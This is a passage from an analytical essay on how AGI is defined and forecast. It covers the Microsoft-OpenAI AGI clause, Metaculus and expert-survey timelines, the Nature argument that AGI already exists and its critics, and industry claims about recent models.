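Ng objects to published benchmarks because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. They can't easily do this for a job that a judge hasn't invented yet. He also thinks Turing's original game rewards the wrong skill, because in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on it, programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. His test includes a training period, so it measures some learning as well as existing ability.

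Ng's test has no physical tasks, and a few days are too short to show whether a system can manage a project for a year. The bigger gap is that Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must attempt. If a judge picks jobs at random, a system that can do 60% of all remote jobs has a 60% chance of passing a test with one job, but only about a 0.6% chance of passing ten in a row. A system that can do 95% of remote jobs would pass all ten about 60% of the time. A single success is weak evidence of generality, but requiring ten out of ten would usually rule out a system that can do "most" work.

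Ng hopes the test will reduce hype. He says that companies promise AGI within a few quarters by quietly lowering the standard for it, and that this misleads students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to fund. He would be pleased if every system failed, because that would make expectations more realistic and reduce the risk of an investment bubble.

### A definition in a contract

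Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Under the two companies' contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it repeated the charter's definition of AGI almost word for word.

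Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such an agreement needs something more concrete than OpenAI's charter. In December 2024, The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial threshold in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

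The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as an addition to the charter's wording rather than a replacement for it. On that reading, a narrow but hugely profitable product would not have counted as AGI. A system that outperformed people at nearly everything could still have failed if competitors sold equally good systems at close to cost and nobody made much profit. "Ability to generate" also requires forecasting future earnings, and the two companies could easily have disputed the forecast.

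OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's product revenue, according to a Financial Times source cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). On annual sales of $50 billion, that would be $10 billion. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, the payments would continue until an independent expert panel verified OpenAI's declaration that it had reached AGI. Verification would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

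The panel took the final decision away from the company that stood to gain from it. But the announcement did not name the experts or say what evidence they would use, so outsiders could not tell how they would interpret "most" or "outperform". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" only a few months earlier.

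In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether a system met it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, they published new terms that removed the link between AGI and their payments (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

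Neither announcement mentions the AGI clause. Willison infers from the new wording that the clause is no longer in effect, and The Irish Times reports that the companies scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the paper that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

OpenAI still uses the term AGI. In April 2026 it published a new set of principles that concentrate more on the present than its charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But OpenAI's *Our principles* still says that the company may need to work with "other AGI efforts" on safety.

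The clause was a rare case in which billions of dollars depended on a definition of AGI. The two companies tried the charter's wording, a profit figure and a panel, then arranged their business so that they no longer needed to settle the question. This suggests that the charter's wording was too vague for a contract with so much money at stake. It doesn't prove that a workable economic definition is impossible, because Microsoft had good commercial reasons to want a fixed date whatever the definition.

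### Ability and employment

The most obvious evidence that a system meets an economic definition would be that it does work employers used to pay people for. Critics object that a system can be able to do a job long before employers use it for that job. For example, a system might check prescriptions better than any pharmacist in a country where the law still requires a pharmacist to sign each one. It might also cost more than a person, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

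Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: capability, deployment and the transformation of society. In a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median forecast for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task. The charter's wording concerns capability, so a legal ban on automated pharmacists would not stop a system from qualifying. But employment figures used to decide whether it qualifies would reflect the ban as well as the system's capability.

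Tests that imitate human work may be a poor guide to how useful a machine is. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that people who design tests for humans assume that a human will take them, and that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over one person's part in it.

The time spent checking an agent's work helps explain why success rates and adoption can diverge. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, an agent attempts it for almost nothing, and the employee needs 15 minutes to check the result and a full hour to redo a failure. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the employee spends an average of 63 minutes per task, so the firm is better off without it. At 80%, the average drops to 27 minutes, so the firm would adopt the agent and might need fewer employees, even though a person still checks every piece of work. Widespread adoption is therefore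 weak evidence that systems are "highly autonomous", and adoption can be low even when a system sometimes does the job perfectly. Surveys of whether firms use AI at all are even less informative, because they count a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot.

Supporters of economic definitions can reply that the lag makes the definition hard to game. It is easier for a developer to train a model for a benchmark than to persuade thousands of employers to keep paying for bad work. This argument is strong when customers pay the full cost and have used a system for long enough to notice its mistakes. It is weaker when investors subsidise the price, or when firms buy AI mainly because their competitors have. The lag also makes employment figures a poor warning sign, since a system could have an ability for years before it affected them.

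The best evidence would come from giving agents and professionals the same large, representative sample of complete jobs. Testers would record how often each agent finished without help, how its work compared with the professionals' work, and what it cost. Employment figures could then show how much of the agents' ability firms were using.

### The verdict on current systems

The broadest reading includes physical jobs and counts whole jobs or hours, which puts a language model of late 2026 at a large disadvantage because it can't clean a room or lay a roof. The models have a much better case on a narrower reading that covers only computer-based work, but they would have to outperform people across most of that work without close supervision. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't settle whether they do, because it doesn't compare either model with professionals.

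Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated AGI as a future development, using a definition easier to meet than the charter's. They suggested that policymakers reconsider long timelines once AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Their report predates Astra, so it isn't evidence that the newest models fall short of AGI. No one has shown that those models meet the charter's definition, and even good results on paid work would not settle the question until OpenAI said whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs, hours or wages.

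## How the definition changes the forecast date

Every forecasting question about AGI needs criteria that define words like "most" precisely enough for someone to decide whether a forecast came true. Those criteria amount to an operational definition. Two of the best-known questions are on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. On 26 July 2026, their median dates were August 2028 and October 2032. Each is the date by which forecasters expect one system to pass a particular list of tests, though people often quote them as dates for AGI.

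### "Weakly general" AI

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) is the easier question. Its earlier title on Metaculus was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, so the site has already relabeled one definition of AGI as a definition of weakly general AI.

The question requires a single unified system, which rules out a combination of four separate programs. According to the wording that Our World in Data (2023) reproduced, the system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do.

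- *Conversation.* It must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, the competition that Ng criticised. No program won that medal before the competition ended. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, so current systems can probably do this, though nobody has staged the same contest for them.
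- *Ambiguous sentences.* It must score 90% on Winograd schemas, such as working out what "it" means in "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall". GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one large set in 2023, and its successors very probably clear the mark.
- *School mathematics.* It must reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers. GPT-4 was already good enough at the maths. The limit on training is the awkward part, because models learn from huge amounts of web text that probably includes many old papers.
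- *A video game.* It must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the normal controls. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a current system could manage this, but the leading companies don't appear to have published such a run.

A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle the question. If people dispute the claim, a small panel votes.

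Current systems seem able to do most of this, yet the forecast date has moved further away. The Metaculus median was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, 17 October 2027 by the end of that October, and August 2028 by July 2026. It could have moved this far without forecasters losing confidence in AI. In August 2025 they put a 25% chance on a date before 9 January 2026, and when that day passed with the question still open, the 25% had to move to later dates. A rough interpolation between the published quartiles puts the new median in the second half of 2028, about where it ended up. The delay may largely be because no company has a strong reason to train a model on fewer than ten SAT papers and then test it on an old Atari game.

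### The "first general AI system"

The harder question also requires a unified system, but its four tasks only have to be possible for some humans.

- *A long conversation.* The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions. Success in five-minute chats is weak evidence here, and no one is known to have run a test like this successfully.
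- *Robotics.* Given suitable robot hands and ordinary instructions, it must assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. No public demonstration appears to meet this criterion.
- *Knowledge.* It must average 90% on a large multiple-choice exam that Hendrycks and others published in 2020, with at least 75% in every subject. The best models have reached the average. The minimum is harder to confirm, partly because the answer key contains mistakes, which are especially common in virology.
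- *Programming.* It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level coding problems at the first attempt. Current models solve much harder problems, but developers rarely report scores on this set any more.

A system must meet all four of Metaculus's criteria, so the forecast date depends on which one is met last. A model could write excellent software, but the question would stay open until a robot could assemble a toy car. Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI. That is true of the exams, but the robotics criterion sets a higher bar than definitions limited to computer work, which don't require a robot.

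This median has been steadier. It was June 2033 in October 2025 and, according to Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the question page, September 2032 in March 2026. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a small prediction market that settles by the same criteria, has shown an expected date in 2036. That figure is an average, which a few very late guesses can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with a median.

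### Experts and researchers

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records on shorter-range predictions. In April and May, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The definition changes even within the post, where a footnote describes AGI as beating *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of such tasks.

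The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming that it did arrive by then, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Without that assumption, both dates would be later. Given a 20% chance of no AGI this century, the total probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% the experts reached at 2050 and the 75% they reached at 2065, so their unconditional median would be around 2057.

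AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2042. When respondents were asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the median date was 2098.

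| Milestone | Main requirement | Forecast made | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Four tests, including an Atari game | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Four tests, including a robot | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and cheaper | December 2024 | 2042 |
| The expert panel's AGI | 90th-percentile professional, non-physical work | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
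| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

A more recent poll, run by Cybernews in October 2026, used an easier definition: a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031. The poll was small and run by a news site, so it deserves less weight than the panel or the AI Impacts survey.

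### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The two Metaculus medians are just over four years apart. They come from the same site on the same day, and from crowds that probably overlap a lot, so most of the gap is likely due to their different criteria.

Wording made a much bigger difference in the AI Impacts survey, where the two dates were 56 years apart. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the previous round, which produced the 69-year gap Sarma and colleagues cite, asked some participants one question and the rest the other. The definitions alone can't justify gaps this large, because if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. The survey team doesn't know why the dates differ so much. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture nurses and judges, while "task" makes them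 think of something smaller.

The forecast date also depends on who answers. On the expert panel's AGI question, the forecasts of experts and superforecasters were only three years apart. On a more concrete question about when AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success, the medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All groups answered the same wording at the same time.

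Experts also disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from those companies, which is a reason for caution about the 2042 date.

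Finally, opinions change quickly. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2047 between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, then to 2042 a year later. Some forecasts go out of date almost at once. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

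The panel's date is 2050, later than AI Impacts' date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence. Definitions can't explain this, because doing *every* task better and more cheaply than people is harder than beating good professionals at most desk work. Timing can't explain it either, because AI Impacts asked more than a year earlier and its dates have been getting earlier, so one would expect the older survey to give a later date. The most likely explanations are differences between the people surveyed or in how the questions were put. For instance, the panel had to predict when a majority of its own members would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be well after it does.

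To separate these influences, someone would have to put the same definitions to different groups at the same time. At present, only two of the four cells in this comparison have a date:

| | Metaculus's general AI | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | 2032 | Unknown |
| The panel's experts | Unknown | 2050 |

If Metaculus forecasters gave 2048 for the panel's definition, the definition would account for most of the 18-year gap. If they gave 2034, most of the gap would come from differences between the two groups of forecasters. Researchers could fill in the table by randomly assigning definitions within each group, and could measure the effect of time by repeating the exercise every year. They should also ask some people about both milestones to see whether anyone gives the harder one an earlier date.

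Even a complete table wouldn't show which group was right. Judging that requires the forecasters' track record on questions that resolve soon, such as those about programming scores.

### Irving's long drive

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to a region at the end of a long drive. Everyone agrees on the direction from far away, and the borders look vague only on arrival. On this view, arguments about whether a system is AGI are a sign that AGI is close. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* uses a holiday in New York to make the same argument. A commenter objected that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, and nobody takes that as evidence that it is near.

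In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner uses a similar image but focuses more on its implications for the term itself. She describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud whose details hardly mattered while all existing systems were narrow and far from it.

The Metaculus medians fit Irving's comparison fairly well. In July 2026, the easier milestone was about two years away and the harder one about four years beyond that, so the choice of milestone mattered more than the time left before the easier one. The AI Impacts surveys fit it less well because, if the gaps between their milestones reflect vague borders, the borders were just as vague when both milestones seemed far off. In 2022, Sarma and colleagues' figures put the milestones 104 years apart, nearly three times the wait for the nearer one. In 2024, they were 56 years apart, about three times the wait.

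The comparison is more convincing as an explanation of why people have started arguing than as a way to estimate a date. It may show that current systems are close to meeting the easiest definitions, but it doesn't show how much longer the hardest ones will take. The experts who gave 2050 may have had those harder definitions in mind.

### Forecasts about invention

None of these questions requires an AI to invent a specialised tool independently. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself could still satisfy Metaculus's criteria. The panel's definition covers scientific jobs but allows failure on 10% of the tasks, and inventing a new kind of tool could easily be among them. "Every task" in the AI Impacts survey should include invention, but we cannot tell whether respondents had it in mind.

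Two of the panel's other questions are closer to the AlphaFold-invention test. For the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. But this includes cases where AI only helps, and the result would be a proof, whereas the test requires AI to invent a tool independently. The other question offers three scenarios for 2030, and in the fastest one AI independently develops cures for cancer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticizes the Forecasting Research Institute's survey for making respondents choose one of the three, without the option to answer "none of these". Each scenario also bundles many developments together, so the answers don't give a probability for the cancer cures alone.

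Some milestones concern AI research. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses one called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. OpenAI has a more ambitious target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it repeated in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*.

OpenAI's milestone is closer to the invention test than either Metaculus question is, because building AlphaFold was largely AI research. But the milestone is a company's goal rather than a forecast, and it covers only one occupation. A system could meet it without being able to assemble a model car or do an accountant's job. Such a system could also fail the invention test if people still chose which problems it worked on.

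## The claim that AGI has already arrived

Some people think AGI already exists, although forecasters treat it as a future event. About a fifth of the researchers in Cybernews's October 2026 poll thought it had arrived, and the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia agree. Four academics had made the same claim in the journal *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

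### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. The paper explains this in terms of breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and depth (doing those things well rather than superficially).

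A system needs enough of both, and they judge what is enough by comparison with clear cases, such as human beings, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They set no exact cutoff because "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", according to the extracts in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers.

They also list four things that general intelligence does not require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, and superhuman abilities. Nobody doubts that physicists have general intelligence, though none knows all of physics and few could draft a contract. The comparison is therefore with one person rather than humanity as a whole. In an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California, Chen says that if individual humans have general intelligence, "current LLMs do too".

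The evidence comes in three tiers:

- *Turing-test level.* The system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. In the 2025 experiment where GPT-4.5 scored 73%, judges took it for the human more often than they did the real people.
- *Expert level.* The system wins gold medals in olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
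- *Superhuman level.* The system makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues think that the best models have reached the first two levels. They don't require the third, because very few people reach it. They also argue that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, by talking to them and watching them solve problems, without looking inside their heads.

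The 73% result shows that a model can seem human for five minutes, but it is weak evidence of breadth. The expert tier is better evidence, though "several fields" doesn't specify how many. Inventing a tool like AlphaFold would presumably belong to the third tier, so this argument doesn't depend on whether a model could do it.

### Replies to the usual objections

Chen and colleagues answer several common reasons for denying that language models are generally intelligent.

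- *They state falsehoods as fact.* People also have false memories and biases. A commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, whereas a model's mistakes are unpredictable. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's stated confidence with its errors.
- *They need far more data than a child does.* A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is a good answer under a performance-based definition but not under Chollet's.
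- *They have no model of the world.* A system has one if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances, such as whether a full glass would spill if a waiter tilted the tray.
- *They have no goals of their own.* An oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent.
- *They have no body.* People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

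The last two replies drew objections from philosophers on Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body shows a bias towards humans, but Daniel Story points out that their definition refers to what humans can do. If controlling a body counts as a cognitive task, the alien on the radio may be intelligent without meeting the definition. Chen and colleagues could avoid this problem by excluding physical tasks, as DeepMind's scheme does.

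Will Conner objects to the oracle example, suggesting that *general* intelligence may require a system to form and pursue new goals in unfamiliar situations. An oracle could tell a chemist why an experiment had failed, but it would never decide to run one. If he is right, the oracle shows only that a system can have some intelligence without forming and pursuing such goals.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the argument shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many definitions of AGI add requirements, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A reader could agree that current models have general intelligence in Chen's sense and still deny that they meet that requirement.

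### Real intelligence or an imitation

Other critics think no amount of good performance would be enough. In the blog post *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) argues that the definition is circular, because a "cognitive" task normally means one that requires intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he has found gold, since pyrite fits it too. Similarly, a definition based on what a system can do may fit an imitation of intelligence as well as the real thing.

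Feser holds that intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He says that computers respond to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. He therefore thinks better training would produce only a better imitation of intelligence, just as a stage magician who improves his tricks gets no closer to real magic.

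Tim Maudlin, writing on Daily Nous, uses an old thought experiment about a look-up table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would pass any test by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a 30-character alphabet allows about 5 × 10^147 messages of just 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this, but says the example still shows that good answers don't prove intelligence. He thinks it is reasonable to consider how a system produces its answers, just as a shopper who normally recognises fruit by sight should be more careful after learning that fakes are on sale.

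The table is a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence is nothing more than giving good answers. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because they are far too small to contain such a table and must produce their answers in some other way. Maudlin cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being impossibly large, but he assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

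In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, roughly the view that something is a mind because of what it does rather than what it is made of. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci describes his letter to *Nature* arguing that human minds and language models are not directly comparable.

Another benchmark would not settle these disputes, because they are about meaning. Feser could accept every test result that Chen and colleagues cite and still reject their conclusion. His objections have less force against definitions that measure only performance. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, list the abilities they want to test, so a grader can mark an algebra answer without deciding whether the system understood algebra. But Chen and colleagues claim that the systems are intelligent, so they need to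 answer Feser.

### Evidence that models are less flexible than they seem

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the critic Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues in part that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that people have weakened the term to fit what models can do. Goertzel and Legg did emphasise breadth and adaptability, but they never agreed on a pass mark, so current systems could fall short of the original idea without failing any original test.

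Their evidence about how models behave is more useful. In one study they cite, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models gave confident ratings even when the text included a warning that the facts were uncertain. In a medical study, models still answered correctly when key information was missing, which suggests they were relying on something other than the facts of the case. Small changes to the questions also made their answers unstable.

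They also play down models' solutions to some of the open problems collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They cite Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, for the view that models got these results mainly by quickly searching and recombining known techniques. Some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

Both studies date from 2025, before Astra, so they are better evidence about the models Chen and colleagues were discussing than about the systems of late 2026. Repeating them on newer models might give different results. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is much weaker evidence, because it is a forecast and firms can be slow to use an ability that already exists.

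### The claims from industry

Business leaders have usually offered looser definitions than the academics. The investment firm Sequoia, quoted in Briggs's *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Its example was an agent that did a recruiter's search in 31 minutes by trying ideas and changing course when they failed. Sequoia admits that the definition is imprecise. The definition doesn't specify what a system must figure out or how often it must succeed.

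In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." According to Geo News (2026), Fridman had suggested the standard of an AI that could run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. R&D World reports that Huang had in mind an agent that creates a hugely popular app, which then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

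Huang's version of the standard leaves out most of what running a company involves, such as keeping customers and replacing a product that stops selling. Luck could also play a large part. If a million agents each released an app and one became a sensation, its success would be weak evidence of that agent's ability. The example was also hypothetical, as Huang did not name an agent that had built such a business.

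Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. He expected it within a couple of years, in a "jagged" form that would be superhuman at many tasks and still fail at some easy ones, but could do almost any intellectual task that people do at a computer.

Brockman had become more confident by the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might later date the creation of AGI to this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In an interview quoted by AGI Society, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

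Three days later, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's official account had not used the term when it announced Astra with a list of benchmark results, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

AGI Society says that neither man gave a definition. The Next Web reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", which it wrongly attributes to the company's charter. The claim is hard to check even with that phrase. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans the phrase meant and what the systems had to be smarter at. Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's post did not mention the billion-dollar company.

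Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus accusing Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly did, because Nvidia had sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This is a good reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

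### What the doubters would accept as evidence

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. One such failure would show that Astra isn't AGI if AGI must be able to do everything a person can, but not if it only has to do most things. Brockman had already said that he expected AGI to fail at some easy tasks.

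*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. If this is right, Walsh and Brockman could agree about all of Astra's strengths and weaknesses and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

Rebecca Johnson doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her objection applies equally to Huang's announcement and to a confident announcement that Astra is *not* AGI.

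The economist Basil Halperin looks for evidence in financial markets. He told Roytburg that faster growth should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow by 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%. They are far lower, and Astra's release barely moved them. Halperin also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases.

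The bond market is a useful check on predictions of explosive growth but a poor test of what Astra can do, because a system can be highly capable well before it has large economic effects. Halperin also tested GPT-5.6 himself by asking it to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. An employer might reasonably count that supervision against GPT-5.6, but Huang and Brockman were talking about a different model.

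### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. ARC Prize had tested Astra independently on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI had reported other scores itself, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are not directly comparable, and without human scores on the same tasks they don't show whether Astra is above or below human level.

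The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the older proposals, one of which was Turing's imitation game. It is reasonable to expect a newer model to do at least as well at the game, but companies change a model's manner as well as its abilities, so only a new trial could confirm this.

The other was the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something that its designers can't explain by referring to its design. This was a demanding standard for programs that people wrote line by line. It may be too easy for a language model, because its developers can't fully explain how it produces even an ordinary paragraph. Leon Bergen, one of the four *Nature* authors, says researchers still lack a detailed account of how these models' abilities emerged.

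The society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It reviews proposals including Wozniak's coffee test, the robot student test, Nilsson's employment test, and benchmarks for robots, self-driving cars and automated laboratories. Astra has no body, but this counts against it only if AGI includes physical work, which Chen and colleagues say it doesn't.

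### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The society also included the ten-task list, which Marcus had cited in his response to Huang. Marcus and Brundage published the list in December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, as the terms of a bet. They divided the tasks into three levels of difficulty and set the pass mark at eight successes.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and explain the plot |
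| | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
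| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| | Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. Developers can't divide the tasks among ten separate systems, but they may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost. Under the bet's terms, that could be about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel of judges decides the result.

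Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice if it doesn't. If the winner kept the money instead, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even.

Only six tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system has to do at least two of the hardest four. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair if critics use the list as a minimum standard, because hardly any human could do eight of the ten. Roytburg makes this mistake by presenting the list as what a well-educated adult can do, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus and Brundage claim only that success would be strong evidence for generality, so failing the test would not show that a system lacked it.

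The eight-task rule also lets a system skip any two tasks. Inventing a tool like AlphaFold would fall under the scientific discovery task, so a system could win the bet for Brundage without being able to invent one.

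## What it took to invent AlphaFold

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and an AI that passed the invention test would have to do work of comparable calibre. DeepMind built on the work of biologists, who had defined the problem, collected most of the data and organised a fair contest long before the company entered it.

### The protein-structure problem

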